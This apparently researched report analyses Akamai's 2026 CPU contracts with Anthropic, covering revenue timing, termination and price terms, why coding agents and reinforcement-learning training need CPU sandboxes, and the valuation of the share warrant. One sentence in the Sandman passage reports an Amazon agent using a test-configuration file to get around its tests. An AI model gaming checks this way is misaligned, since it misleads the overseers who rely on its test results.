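Akamai collects about $11.6 billion in total, and the annual run rate is still $1.66 billion. But the payments last eight years and end more than nine years after the companies signed. Even if both actual plans start in late 2027, they will run until late 2034.

Akamai's later figures agree with this run rate. According to Lincoln, management said in November that all the contracts signed in 2026 would bring in about $2.2 billion a year once fully running, which it expected by the end of 2028. The three large contracts that Akamai announced between February and August together average about $457 million a year. Adding the $1.66 billion run rate gives about $2.1 billion, and smaller contracts probably account for the rest.

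Akamai's forecast for 2027 also suggests that the first block of machines will be large. The company expects CIS revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion that year, with only 25% to 30% of it in the first half, which leaves at least $770 million for the second half. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, the existing business would bring in about $218 million in six months, and the three earlier contracts would add about $229 million. Even if the existing business grew by half, more than $200 million of the second-half revenue would have to come from elsewhere.

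Some of that could come from deals Akamai had not yet signed. But the September contract will be worth about $138 million a month at its full rate, so it could supply $200 million fairly quickly if many of the servers came into use at the same time. A few test machines in December would contribute almost nothing. If the service starts a few months late, Akamai could miss its 2027 forecast without losing any of the $11.6 billion. Leighton said the forecast allows for further delays.

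### Why the 2026 revenue forecast did not change

Before the deal, Akamai forecast 2026 revenue of $4.49 billion at the midpoint, according to StockStory's *Akamai's (NASDAQ:AKAM) Q2 CY2026* (2026). The company did not change that forecast after signing the contract, which is worth more than twice as much.

Akamai does not expect to run any servers for Anthropic under the September plans until late 2027, so the plans add nothing to its 2026 revenue. But it raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure by about $1.7 billion to buy memory and other scarce parts early.

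In November, Akamai lowered its revenue forecast to between $4.44 billion and $4.465 billion, reducing the midpoint by about $35 million. Most of the reduction came from delays to two other contracts, which pushed roughly $30 million of revenue into 2027, and none of it could have come from the September plans.

### What makes the commitment conditional

Anthropic has agreed to spend $11.6 billion if Akamai provides what it promised. Nordqvist and Novaknown both reported from the Form 8-K that the project plans are subject to requirements on delivery and service availability.

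Delivery means having the capacity ready for Anthropic to use. McGowan said that by November, roughly a year before the first service was due, Akamai had contracted for all the data centre space and power it needed and had secured about 70% of the hardware, memory and other components.

Contracts with suppliers do not guarantee on-time delivery. The delays in late 2026 came from suppliers and from other companies' data centres, and the September contract depends on both. That contract is also more than four times as large as the three earlier contracts combined. McGowan said the 2026 delays would not trigger penalties, which is reassuring about short delays, but a year's delay might be treated quite differently.

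Availability is the share of time that a service works. A hypothetical requirement of 99.9% would allow about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, while 99.99% would allow about four. Suppliers that fall slightly short of such a target often give the customer a credit.

Anthropic may end a project plan after a material outage, under conditions specified in the agreement. Because this right applies to a plan, a bad outage in one block of capacity would not necessarily put all $11.6 billion at risk.

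The master agreement also allows termination for a material breach that the company at fault does not fix. Under a clause like this, one company typically notifies the other of the breach and can end the agreement only if the other fails to fix it within a set period. For example, a supplier that delivered the wrong machines could keep the contract by replacing them in time.

Anthropic can also terminate if one of its direct competitors takes control of Akamai. A rival that owned Akamai would run some of Anthropic's computing and might learn how much Anthropic used and what it paid. OpenAI would presumably count as a direct competitor. Google is a less clear case, because it makes competing models but also supplies Anthropic with chips.

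This clause could affect Akamai's shareholders even if nobody uses it. A competitor of Anthropic that bought Akamai would risk losing Akamai's largest contract, so it would probably offer less or not bid at all. Buyers outside the AI business would not face that risk.

These rights protect Anthropic if Akamai fails to perform or a rival takes control of Akamai. Anthropic could not use any of them simply because it needed fewer CPUs or found a cheaper supplier, so the $11.6 billion is much firmer than a forecast of customer spending. Akamai still depends on Anthropic being able to pay for seven years.

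If Anthropic ended a plan early, Akamai could offer the machines to other customers. Many companies could use them, but finding enough to replace a contract this large would be hard.

### How the price can change

According to McGowan, the contract has a mechanism for adjusting the price of the committed capacity if costs rise for components that Akamai has not yet ordered. This is meant to protect Akamai's profit margin.

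Suppose Akamai still has to order parts that would have cost $1 billion when it signed, and their price rises by 20%. An adjustment would shift some or all of the extra $200 million, which Akamai would otherwise pay itself, to Anthropic through higher payments. Parts that Akamai had already secured would not be affected.

The mechanism matters because Akamai agreed to the deal more than a year before the service starts, and memory was so scarce at the time that Akamai was buying it far in advance. The mechanism moves part of the risk of rising prices to Anthropic. McGowan described it as applying to components, so it seems to protect Akamai less from other risks, such as a late data centre or higher staff costs.

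### The further $9 billion

Some reports valued the deal at about $20 billion. That figure adds a possible expansion of up to $9 billion to the $11.6 billion, but Anthropic has not committed to spend the extra money.

Anthropic and Akamai must agree on the terms of each further $3 billion purchase of computing, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*. People often call this expansion an option, but Anthropic has no preset price at which it can insist on buying, as someone with an option to buy a house usually does.

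If Anthropic wanted more servers in 2029, for example, it would have to negotiate the quantity, price and starting date with Akamai. Akamai could ask for a higher price if CPUs were scarce by then, but if they were plentiful, Anthropic could use cheaper offers from other suppliers to push the price down, or buy from those suppliers instead.

Akamai has already agreed to give Anthropic the right to buy more of its shares, under a warrant, if Anthropic commits to further purchases. The right would grow in three steps, when those further commitments reach $3 billion, $6 billion and $9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What the Next Billion Costs*, found in the warrant agreement that only commitments beyond the two September plans count towards these steps. The totals are cumulative, so four purchases of $750 million would reach the first step.

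A $3 billion purchase spread over seven years would add about $430 million a year to Akamai's revenue, and the full $9 billion would add nearly $1.3 billion a year. In its revenue outlook for 2028, Akamai assumes that Anthropic orders none of the $9 billion.

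## Why does an AI company need so many CPUs?

Anthropic's largest contract with Akamai is for CPUs, even though its models run on GPUs and other AI chips. The likely reason is that customers increasingly use Claude as an agent. A chatbot needs little besides the model to answer a question, but an agent fixing a bug also needs a computer on which to open files, run programs and test its changes. Most of that work runs on CPUs.

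### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a shop's website charges people twice if they double-click "Pay", and a developer asks an agent to fix it.

1. A control program called a harness, which runs on a CPU, sends the request to the model along with a list of tools the model can use.
2. The model, running on GPUs, writes a command, such as one that searches the shop's code for the word "payment". The model only produces text, so it cannot run the command itself.
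3. The harness runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated working environment that holds a copy of the code. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the real website is unaffected.
4. The harness sends the result back to the model, which asks to open a file and then to change a few lines.
5. The model asks for the tests. CPUs build the program and run several hundred checks, which might take two minutes. The GPUs serve other users in the meantime.
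6. One test fails. The model reads the error message and tries again, until all the tests pass.

Many of these commands are light work. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of one coding agent's tool calls were for searching text, displaying files and finding files. Building and testing software is much heavier. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that a typical sandbox needed about 0.8 gigabytes of memory at its peak, but the largest reached 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing.

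The sandbox also has to stay open while the model generates its next command, because that command depends on the files and programs that earlier commands left behind. So the sandbox takes up memory even when its processor is idle.

### The same split in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and making its successful behaviour more likely. For coding, the model might try to fix the same bug eight times, each time in a separate sandbox. The training system then copies each proposed fix into a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there, so one bug can require 16 sandboxes.

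A common method compares each attempt's score with its group's average. If two of the eight fixes pass and a pass scores 1, the average is 0.25. The two successes score 0.75 above average and the six failures 0.25 below. The GPUs then adjust the model to behave more like it did in the successful attempts.

Amazon built a system called Sandman to run these sandboxes. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system created 3.1 million of them in two weeks for 122 training runs, with up to 11,858 open at once. One of Amazon's agents had used a test-configuration file to get around the tests, and grading in a separate sandbox makes this kind of cheating harder.

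The Chinese AI company DeepSeek works on a larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of the company's system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once. Training a later model raised demand across the whole system to millions of sandboxes at once (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

Training of this kind can need far more CPUs than an ordinary GPU server contains. Nvidia's DGX B200 server has eight GPUs and 112 CPU cores. Each core can handle two streams of instructions, and cloud companies usually sell each stream as a virtual CPU (vCPU), so the server has 28 vCPUs per GPU. To train a model that operates desktop software, *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) used 32 GPUs of the same generation and 70 separate CPU servers, or 140 vCPUs per GPU. The CPU servers ran up to 1,120 desktops. The model was small, with 4 billion parameters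 in its language part. A frontier model needs more GPUs for the same number of desktops, so its ratio would be lower.

The CPU servers in that project were rented cloud machines that exchanged data with the GPU cluster over a relay. DeepSeek also keeps its sandboxes on a separate network from its GPU servers, partly because the sandboxes run unchecked code. Anthropic can therefore buy CPUs from one company and run its models on GPUs from others.

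### How much of the time goes to CPUs

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports early measurements of five kinds of agent running on two machines with fast CPUs. One machine had an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, the GPU that Akamai chose for Inference Cloud, and the other had a faster H200.

With the slower GPU, a coding agent spent 25% to 38% of its time running code, depending on the set of problems. With the faster one it spent up to 65%, because the model finished its part sooner. An agent that searched a large collection of documents spent more than 80% of its time on the search.

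These shares are probably too high for a company like Anthropic. The study used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model usually takes longer on each step. Two of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

Hong tested ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks, using a model that DeepSeek ran remotely. Running tools took about 22% to 43% of the time, and waiting for the model took about 47% to 78%.

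Chang and colleagues compared ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and other parts outside the language model took at least as much time as the model. Their share of the time was highest, at about 90%, for an agent doing machine-learning research, but some of its experiments ran on GPUs, so time outside the model is not always CPU time.

| Workload | Measured by | Share of time outside the model |
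|---|---|---|
| Coding, slower GPU | Raj and colleagues | 25–38% |
| Coding, faster GPU | Raj and colleagues | Up to 65% |
| Document search | Raj and colleagues | 81–83%, up to 89% with the faster GPU |
| Coding, ten frameworks | Hong | About 22–43% for tools |
| Operating a desktop | Chang and colleagues | Over 70% |
| Coding during training | Yan and colleagues | 9–26% of a sandbox's life |

Jon Alexander, Akamai's senior vice president for cloud technology, said that CPUs account for up to 90.6% of the delay in agentic work, according to Fierce Network's *Akamai warns of an agentic AI 'latency crisis'*. In the measurements above, only document search and the machine-learning experiments come close to that figure. Coding, which is probably a large part of what Anthropic's agents do, is well below it.

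The CPU's share of energy can be much smaller than its share of time. Raj and colleagues measured the energy each machine used beyond what it uses when idle. For the coding agent, the CPU used 10% to 16% of that energy with up to eight tasks running at once, and 33% with 128. For document search, the CPU used 61%.

Giving a single coding agent more cores speeds it up only slightly. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded model responses on a desktop computer so that the agent issued the same commands each time. Going from one core to four made the typical task 3% to 5% faster. Some other work benefits much more, such as a question-answering task in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) that searches documents. It ran 5.4 times faster with one extra core and a limit on how many tools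 could run at once.

For coding, the number of agents matters more than the number of cores each one gets. When Raj and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128 on a 72-core machine, commands took nearly twice as long on average, while the model's steps took only 6% longer. A shortage of CPUs can leave expensive GPUs idle, so it makes sense to have spare CPUs.

### How many servers would a million agents need?

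If a company has 1 million coding agents working at once, each with its own sandbox, the number of CPUs it needs depends mostly on whether it reserves processors for each agent or lets agents share them.

Amazon reserves two vCPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory for each sandbox. A server with 96 vCPUs can hold 46 sandboxes alongside its own software, so a million agents need about 21,700 servers. Some of Amazon's servers run out of memory first and hold only 21 sandboxes; using only those would raise the total to about 47,600. *Beyond Energy* (2026) used a similar allotment of 1.5 vCPUs and 12 gigabytes per agent, based on what its agents had been using.

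DeepSeek's sandboxes share processors because most agents are waiting for the model at any given moment. The 380,000 sandboxes run on about 160 large servers with 30,000 cores in total, or nearly 13 sandboxes per core.

| | Reserved, as at Amazon | Shared, as at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per server | 46 | About 2,400 |
| Cores per agent | 1 (two vCPUs) | About 0.08 |
| Cores for 1 million agents | 1 million | About 79,000 |
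| Servers for 1 million agents | About 21,700 | About 420 larger ones |

At hypothetical prices of 2 to 4 cents an hour per core, Anthropic's $11.6 billion would rent roughly 4.7 million to 9.5 million cores. That is enough for one agent per core with Amazon's method, or about 60 million to 120 million agents with DeepSeek's. The lower range of agents is easier to believe, since DeepSeek alone has needed millions of sandboxes at once. Anthropic may therefore be planning for more CPU use per agent than in DeepSeek's figures, or for a very large increase in the number of agents. It may also be paying more per core.

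### What the companies have said

Akamai attributes the contract to Anthropic's "accelerating CPU workload demands" (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*), a phrase that could describe almost anything that runs on a CPU.

Akamai has been more specific about agents in general. Alexander told Fierce Network that CPUs run the harness, call tools, read files and execute the code that models write. Akamai argued in an article about Anthropic's Managed Agents that the computing underneath the product is "exactly what companies like Akamai provide". Both statements make a case for Akamai's services, and neither describes what Anthropic will do with these servers.

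The idea that Anthropic needs the CPUs for agents is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Agents and their training use a lot of CPU capacity, and it is hard to think of anything else at an AI company that would need so much more of it so quickly. Some of the servers could still do ordinary jobs, such as storing conversations, running websites and preparing text for training.

It is harder to tell how Anthropic will divide the capacity between customers' agents and training. The split affects how much Akamai's many locations are worth to Anthropic. A training sandbox can be almost anywhere, because no user is waiting for it. Alexander argues that a customer's agent should run near the data it uses, such as a company's sales records. Igal Elbaz, AT&T's chief technology officer, doubts that it is worth going "all the way to the far edge" to save a millisecond or two, since cities already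 have plenty of fast computing.

### Will the demand last?

Faster AI chips would probably increase the need for CPUs. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, seven for the model and three for the tools. If the chips become twice as fast, the model takes 3.5 minutes and the whole task takes 6.5, so the tools' share of the time rises from 30% to 46%. The same number of AI chips can also handle twice as many tasks, and each still needs three minutes of tool time, so the company needs twice as much CPU capacity to keep the chips busy.

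Better software could reduce the amount each agent needs. Amazon's sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lives waiting for the model, so there is a lot to save by sharing processors. Several groups have found other savings:

- *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) let many agents share one running copy of an application while keeping their work separate. This cut memory per agent by up to 9.2 times and allowed up to 6.2 times as many attempts in the same period.
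- Chang and colleagues moved the contents of idle sessions out of memory, which reduced memory use by 4.6 times. Some real sessions sat idle for hours.
- Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four types of sandbox and projected that the worst would need 1.8 times as much machine time as the best. They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes.

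Only so many sandboxes can share a machine efficiently. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) used lighter sandboxes than usual, but running 256 of them on one machine still slowed them down because they competed for processors and storage.

Anthropic could also leave more of the work to its customers' machines. Its coding tool, Claude Code, can run commands on a developer's laptop, in which case Anthropic only has to run the model. This suits a developer at the computer, but not a company that wants hundreds of agents working overnight.

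Each agent will probably need less CPU capacity in a few years, but there will probably be many more agents. So far the growth in agents seems to outweigh the savings per agent, since DeepSeek needed more and more sandboxes even as it packed them tightly. Anthropic has committed to pay for its reserved capacity for seven years, so any savings would matter to Akamai mainly when Anthropic decides whether to renew or to buy up to $9 billion more.

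### Akamai among Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic buys computing from several companies in different forms.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Amazon | Cloud computing with their own AI chips | Not given by The Next Web |
| SpaceX | All the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with Nvidia GPUs | Over 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs |
| TeraWulf | A lease on a data centre campus in Kentucky | About 401 megawatts, $19bn over 20 years |
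| Nscale | Computing in West Virginia | $45bn |
| Akamai | CPU servers under the September contract | $11.6bn over 7 years |
| Akamai | Computing under the May contract, hardware not announced | $1.8bn over 7 years |

These purchases are too different to rank exactly, but Nscale's contract alone is worth more than three times Akamai's two contracts combined, so Akamai is not Anthropic's main supplier.

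Akamai's September contract is the only purchase in the table that the companies have said is for CPUs. This makes Akamai's role distinct but not secure, because Amazon and Google also rent out enormous numbers of CPUs.

Anthropic is also considering designing its own AI chips, according to The Next Web, which noted that this takes years. Those chips would run models, so they would compete with Nvidia's GPUs and the chips from Google and Amazon. The agents would still need CPUs for their sandboxes.

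## How does Anthropic's warrant on Akamai shares work?

As part of the September deal, Akamai gave Anthropic a warrant, which is a right to buy Akamai shares at a fixed price until a fixed date. It covers shares equal to about 5% of Akamai, for a total price of about $862 million. Anthropic gains the right in stages as it pays Akamai and places further orders. It can then buy the shares at a discount if they are worth more than the fixed price, or let the warrant expire if they are worth less.

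Akamai had never included a warrant in a cloud contract before. Leighton called it "a serious step" but said it "helps bring the companies together", Novaknown reported.

### The shares and the price

The warrant, dated September 18, 2026, covers 387,051 shares of Akamai's Series B preferred stock. Each share converts into 20 common shares, for a total of 7,741,020. Owners of Series B shares would receive the same dividends, and the same part of any money left over if Akamai closed down, as if they had already converted, but they could not vote.

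Anthropic cannot convert the shares while it or a wholly owned subsidiary holds them, but they convert automatically when transferred to anyone else. If Anthropic sold 1,000 of them to a pension fund, for example, the fund would own 20,000 common shares and could vote them. Anthropic can therefore profit from Akamai's shares but gets no say in how Akamai is run. The agreement also limits sales to competitors, though Akamai removed the definition of a competitor from the published copy.

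Anthropic must pay the exercise price in cash. It is $2,226.60 per preferred share, or $111.33 per common share. Cape Fear Advisors found in the filing that $111.33 is the volume-weighted average price of Akamai's common shares over the 30 trading days before the warrant's date. This average gives more weight to prices at which more shares traded. If 1 million shares trade at $110 and 3 million at $112, the volume-weighted average is $111.50, while the simple average of the two prices is $111.

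Averaging over six weeks limits the effect of any one unusual day on the price. It also meant that the price was fixed before Akamai announced the deal on September 24, so Anthropic's price did not reflect the jump in Akamai's shares on the news.

The warrant expires in September 2033, at least a year before the contract ends, so Anthropic will have to decide by then whether to buy the shares.

### How Anthropic earns the shares

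The warrant vests in four parts, each of which becomes usable when Anthropic meets a condition. The last column shows the running total as a percentage of Akamai's common shares in June 2026.

| Condition | Part that vests | Common shares | Cost to exercise | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payment under Project Plan 3 | 40% | 3,096,408 | $345m | 2.15% |
| $3bn of further commitments | 20% | 1,548,204 | $172m | 3.23% |
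| $6bn of further commitments | 20% | 1,548,204 | $172m | 4.30% |
| $9bn of further commitments | 20% | 1,548,204 | $172m | 5.38% |

Anthropic has to make only one payment to earn the initial 40% of the warrant shares, or about 2% of Akamai's stock, though news reports often said this stock was tied to the $11.6 billion commitment. The payment could be well below the full rate of about $138 million a month, because Akamai will add machines gradually. Unless Anthropic pays in advance, it will probably make the payment once the service starts, in late 2027 or soon after. It would then have nearly six years to use this part of the warrant.

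In the later steps, Anthropic earns shares only when it completes a whole step. It would earn no shares for a further $2.9 billion in commitments, but would earn 1.5 million if those commitments reached $3 billion.

Akamai is offering more shares per dollar for new orders than for the original one. The initial 40% of the warrant's shares is about 267,000 shares per billion dollars of the original $11.6 billion order. Cape Fear Advisors calculated a rate of 516,068 shares per billion for the later steps, almost twice as many.

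If Anthropic fails to pay the full amount due under one of the agreements, Akamai can also reclaim the part of the warrant that relates to the missing payment. This applies even if Anthropic has already exercised the warrant for common stock, and Akamai pays nothing for the shares it cancels. If Anthropic had spent $345 million exercising the initial 40%, it could lose both the shares and the money.

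Before any clawback, Anthropic would get written notice and time to pay, but Akamai redacted the length of that period in the published agreement. A good-faith dispute over a bill suspends the clawback. No more of the warrant vests while a payment is missing, and any unvested part lapses if the agreement it depends on ends.

Anthropic can earn 40% of the warrant with one payment, but the clawback makes this early vesting much less generous because Anthropic has to keep paying its bills to be sure of keeping that portion.

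### What the warrant is worth

If Anthropic exercises the warrant, its gain on each common share is the market price minus $111.33. At a market price of $150, it would gain $38.67 per share, or about $120 million on the 3,096,408 shares in the initial 40% and about $299 million on the whole warrant.

The table compares the warrant's gain at several share prices with the $20.6 billion Anthropic would have committed to spend. It uses that total because the whole warrant vests only if Anthropic adds the full $9 billion.

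| Share price | Gain on initial 40% | As part of $11.6bn | Gain on whole warrant | As part of $20.6bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | None | None | None |
| $125 | $42m | 0.4% | $106m | 0.5% |
| $150 | $120m | 1.0% | $299m | 1.5% |
| $200 | $275m | 2.4% | $686m | 3.3% |
| $300 | $584m | 5.0% | $1,460m | 7.1% |

At $150, then, the warrant is roughly equivalent to a discount of 1% to 1.5%.

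An unexpired warrant is worth more than the gain from exercising it today, because its owner can wait. Suppose the shares trade at $150 and will be worth either $100 or $200 in a year, with equal probability. Exercising now gains $38.67 a share. Waiting gains $88.67 if the price rises to $200 and nothing if it falls to $100, an average of about $44. The expected share price is still $150, so the extra gain comes from the owner's right not to exercise if the price falls.

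Waiting also lets Anthropic keep its cash. At an interest rate of 4%, $862 million earns about $34 million a year. Akamai has not paid dividends, so Anthropic would probably not miss any by waiting.

Investors usually estimate the value of such a right with the Black-Scholes formula, which uses the share price, the exercise price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility, a measure of how much the share price moves. If the interest rate is 4%, annual volatility is 40% and Akamai pays no dividends, then with seven years left and the shares at the exercise price of $111.33, the right to buy one share is worth about $54, although exercising it would gain nothing. With the shares at $150, under the same assumptions, it is worth about $86, more than twice the gain from exercising it.

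On these assumptions, the initial 40% was worth about $168 million at issue, or 1.4% of the $11.6 billion. The whole warrant would have been worth about $420 million had it been certain to vest. These values depend heavily on volatility. At 30% volatility, the right to buy one share would be worth about $45, and at 50%, about $63.

### How much it dilutes other shareholders

Akamai had 144 million common shares outstanding on June 30, 2026. If Anthropic exercised the whole warrant and its shares converted into common shares, there would be 7.7 million more, an increase of 5.4%. Anthropic would then own 5.1% of the company, and an investor who had owned 1% of Akamai would own 0.95%. If Anthropic exercised only the initial 40% of the warrant, that investor would own 0.98%.

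This overstates the cost to other shareholders because Anthropic would pay for its shares. At a market price of $150, Akamai could use the $862 million to buy back about 5.7 million shares. The number of shares would then rise by only 2 million, or 1.4%. At $200, it could buy back fewer shares, and the net increase would be 2.4%. American companies use a similar calculation, the treasury stock method, when they report how warrants affect earnings per share.

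Akamai regularly buys back its own shares. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $410 million on about 3 million of them, at an average price of $134.54. At that pace, Akamai would need between two and three quarters to offset all 7.7 million new shares, if it could afford to keep buying.

### How the warrant affects reported revenue

American accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount. Suppose a supplier raises the price of a service from $100 to $120 and gives the customer $20 worth of its own shares. The supplier must subtract the value of the shares and report $100 of revenue. Otherwise, any company could increase its sales figures by handing out stock. The main exception is for shares that pay for something separate, such as advertising that the supplier buys from the customer.

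The supplier estimates the warrant's value on the grant date, often with a formula like Black-Scholes. It then deducts that amount from revenue gradually, as it delivers the service.

If Akamai valued the initial 40% at $168 million and spread it evenly over $11.6 billion, it would deduct about 1.4 cents from each dollar. In a full year, Anthropic would pay about $1.66 billion and Akamai would report about $1.63 billion in revenue. The deduction would not reduce the cash Akamai receives.

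The supplier normally keeps the original estimate as long as it accounts for the warrant as equity rather than as a liability. The reported cost can therefore differ greatly from the real one. If Akamai's shares reached $300, Anthropic could gain $584 million on the initial 40%, but the total deduction would still be $168 million. Other shareholders would bear the rest through dilution.

The remaining 60% depends on orders that Anthropic may never place. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, clarified in 2025 that a supplier must judge whether its customer is likely to reach purchase targets like these. Akamai leaves the further $9 billion out of its 2028 outlook, so it may well decide not to deduct the value of those shares from revenue yet. If Anthropic committed another $3 billion, the shares it earned would reduce Akamai's revenue by about $84 million,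 or 2.8% of the purchase, on the assumptions above.

Akamai had not disclosed a value for the warrant by September 26, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Any deduction for the warrant would have little effect until the service starts, and such costs can take a long time to appear on the income statement. Cape Fear Advisors described another seller that had paid a customer $350 million and, nine months later, had not yet recorded $349 million of it on its income statement.

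### AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta

AMD, a GPU maker that competes with Nvidia, issued two better-known warrants. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, alongside an agreement for OpenAI to install GPUs that use six gigawatts of power. In February 2026 it made a similar agreement with Meta, including a warrant for up to the same number of shares at the same price.

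| | Akamai's warrant for Anthropic | AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum shares | 7.7 million | 160 million each |
| Approximate part of the supplier | 5% | 10% each |
| Exercise price | $111.33 | $0.01 |
| What the customer must do | Make a first payment, then commit more money | Take delivery of GPUs, in stages up to six gigawatts |
| Share-price targets for vesting | None reported | Yes, rising to $600 for OpenAI's last shares |

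The exercise price matters most, because a one-cent warrant is close to a gift of shares once it vests. If Akamai had charged Anthropic one cent a share for the same 7.7 million shares, Anthropic would have paid about $77,000. At a share price of $150, Anthropic would have gained $1.16 billion, almost four times as much as under the actual warrant. At $100, it would have gained $774 million, while the actual warrant would be worth nothing on exercise.

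AMD's warrant lets OpenAI buy shares for one cent each, but its share-price targets make it less generous than that price suggests. OpenAI cannot get the last of its shares unless AMD's other shareholders have done very well. Still, OpenAI gets almost the full value of each share that vests, whereas Anthropic gets only the amount by which Akamai's share price exceeds $111.33.

### Is the deal circular?

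A deal is circular when a supplier gives money to a customer, which spends it on the supplier's products. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips. Critics worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is, and that a customer's failure would hurt the supplier both as a seller and as an investor. Around 2001, Lucent and other telephone equipment makers were hurt when many customers collapsed after borrowing from them to buy their products.

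Novaknown called Akamai's warrant a "particularly direct version" of the reciprocal arrangements that worry investors, because Anthropic can own more of Akamai by buying more from it. But the deal isn't circular in the sense of Akamai giving Anthropic money to spend. Anthropic pays for the servers, and would pay Akamai up to $862 million more to exercise the warrant.

A better criticism is that Akamai used its shares to buy demand. Cape Fear Advisors compared the September contract with Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, which costs about $1.25 billion a month, or nine times as much per year as the Akamai contract. SpaceX gave Anthropic no equity, but either company can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that Akamai had to give Anthropic equity in return for a long commitment.

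Two contracts are little evidence that length alone explains the equity, and the $1.8 billion contract from May is a counterexample. It also lasts seven years, and the customer was very probably Anthropic, but Akamai did not include a warrant. Anthropic may have asked for more in September because it was committing over six times as much money, or because it had better offers from other suppliers by then.

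The warrant is part of the price, but it seems too small to have created Anthropic's demand for servers. Anthropic would be unlikely to commit $11.6 billion to servers it did not need just to get a warrant worth perhaps $168 million. The warrant could still have helped Akamai beat a rival whose offer was almost as good.

The warrant could have more influence on later orders. At a share price of $150, a further $3 billion purchase would give Anthropic the right to buy shares at an immediate gain of about $60 million, or 2% of the purchase. If four years remained before the warrant expired, that right would be worth about $110 million on the earlier assumptions. A rival that charged 5% less would still be the better choice, because it would save Anthropic $150 million. At $300 a share, however, the immediate gain would be $292 million, nearly 10% of the purchase, which would outweigh a 5% discount.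 Akamai could recover some of this by charging more, since the companies have yet to agree on prices for further orders.

One argument for the warrant is that Anthropic profits from exercising it only if Akamai's shares rise above the market price at the time of the deal, in which case other shareholders profit too. If the shares rose from $111.33 to $150, the 144 million existing shares would gain about $5.6 billion, while Anthropic would gain at most $299 million. A customer with a warrant exercisable at one cent a share could profit even if the supplier's other shareholders lost money.

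This is a good argument for a market-price warrant over a one-cent one, but it does not make the warrant free. Anthropic benefits if Akamai's shares rise but, unlike Akamai's shareholders, loses nothing if they fall. This makes the warrant valuable from the start, which is why the Black-Scholes estimate is well above zero even at $111.33. Anthropic would also profit if the shares rose for reasons unrelated to the contract, such as stronger security sales or a rising stock market.

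News of an order can raise the supplier's share price, which makes the customer's warrant more valuable. Each $10 increase in Akamai's share price adds about $31 million to Anthropic's potential gain on the initial 40%. But Anthropic cannot exercise any of the warrant before its first payment. By then, investors will know much more about whether Akamai can deliver the servers on time and profitably, so a jump based only on the announcement may not last long enough to help Anthropic.

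In a Reuters report that KSL carried, Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne said the potential stake could be seen as "a vote of confidence" in lasting demand for AI computing. The warrant is weak evidence of that, because Anthropic does not have to put any money into the shares. Its promise to pay for seven years of computing is much stronger evidence.

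## What must Akamai build, and how will it pay?

In September 2026 Akamai estimated that Anthropic's initial $11.6 billion commitment would require about $5.5 billion of capital expenditure. Most of this is for servers and their parts, and Akamai has to spend much of it before Anthropic pays for any service. EconoTimes' *Akamai Proposes $2.2 Billion Convertible Senior Note Sale* (2026), citing Akamai's latest quarterly filing, reported that Akamai will receive a significant share of customers' cash only after the equipment is running.

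Akamai had $4.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, most of it recently borrowed, and it sold another $2.2 billion of notes in November. That should pay for the equipment it needs in 2026 and 2027. By 2028 it will need either more cash from its new contracts or more borrowing.

### From a contract to working servers

Akamai rents space in other companies' data centres and owns the machines it puts there. A project like this usually divides up as follows:

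| What the service needs | Who supplies it | How Akamai pays |
|---|---|---|
| Space, power and cooling | Data-centre companies | Rent and electricity bills over many years |
| Servers, including memory | Manufacturers | Capital expenditure, mostly before the service starts |
| Network equipment inside each site | Manufacturers | Capital expenditure, mostly before the service starts |
| Links between sites | Akamai's own network and telecom companies | Partly equipment, partly running costs |
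| Monitoring and repairs | Akamai's engineers and contractors | Running costs |

The work typically goes in this order:

1. Akamai leases space that has enough power, or will have it by a certain date. Power can take the longest, because an electricity company may have to install new equipment first.
2. Akamai orders processors, memory, storage drives and network equipment, and a manufacturer assembles the servers.
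3. Technicians mount the servers in racks and connect them to power and the network.
4. Engineers run the machines at full load, often for a day or more, because faulty parts tend to fail early. They also test the network.
5. The customer checks that it has received what it ordered, and the service begins.

One late item can hold up everything after it. Leighton compared Akamai's delays in late 2026 to a punch list, the small faults a builder must fix before handing over a house. Lincoln reported that two of the first three large CIS contracts were producing revenue by November 5, and that Leighton expected the third to start before the end of the year. Akamai has therefore taken projects through all these steps, but on a much smaller scale than the September contract requires.

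Akamai has already leased all the space and power it needs for that contract, and the cost of the equipment allows a rough estimate of the amount. Suppose $4.5 billion of the $5.5 billion goes on servers that cost $100,000 each, have 384 processor cores and draw 1.5 kilowatts. Akamai would need 45,000 servers and about 68 megawatts, not counting cooling. That would fill 7 to 14 sites of 5 to 10 megawatts each, the size McGowan describes as typical. To install all the servers within a year, technicians would have to set up more than 120 a day.

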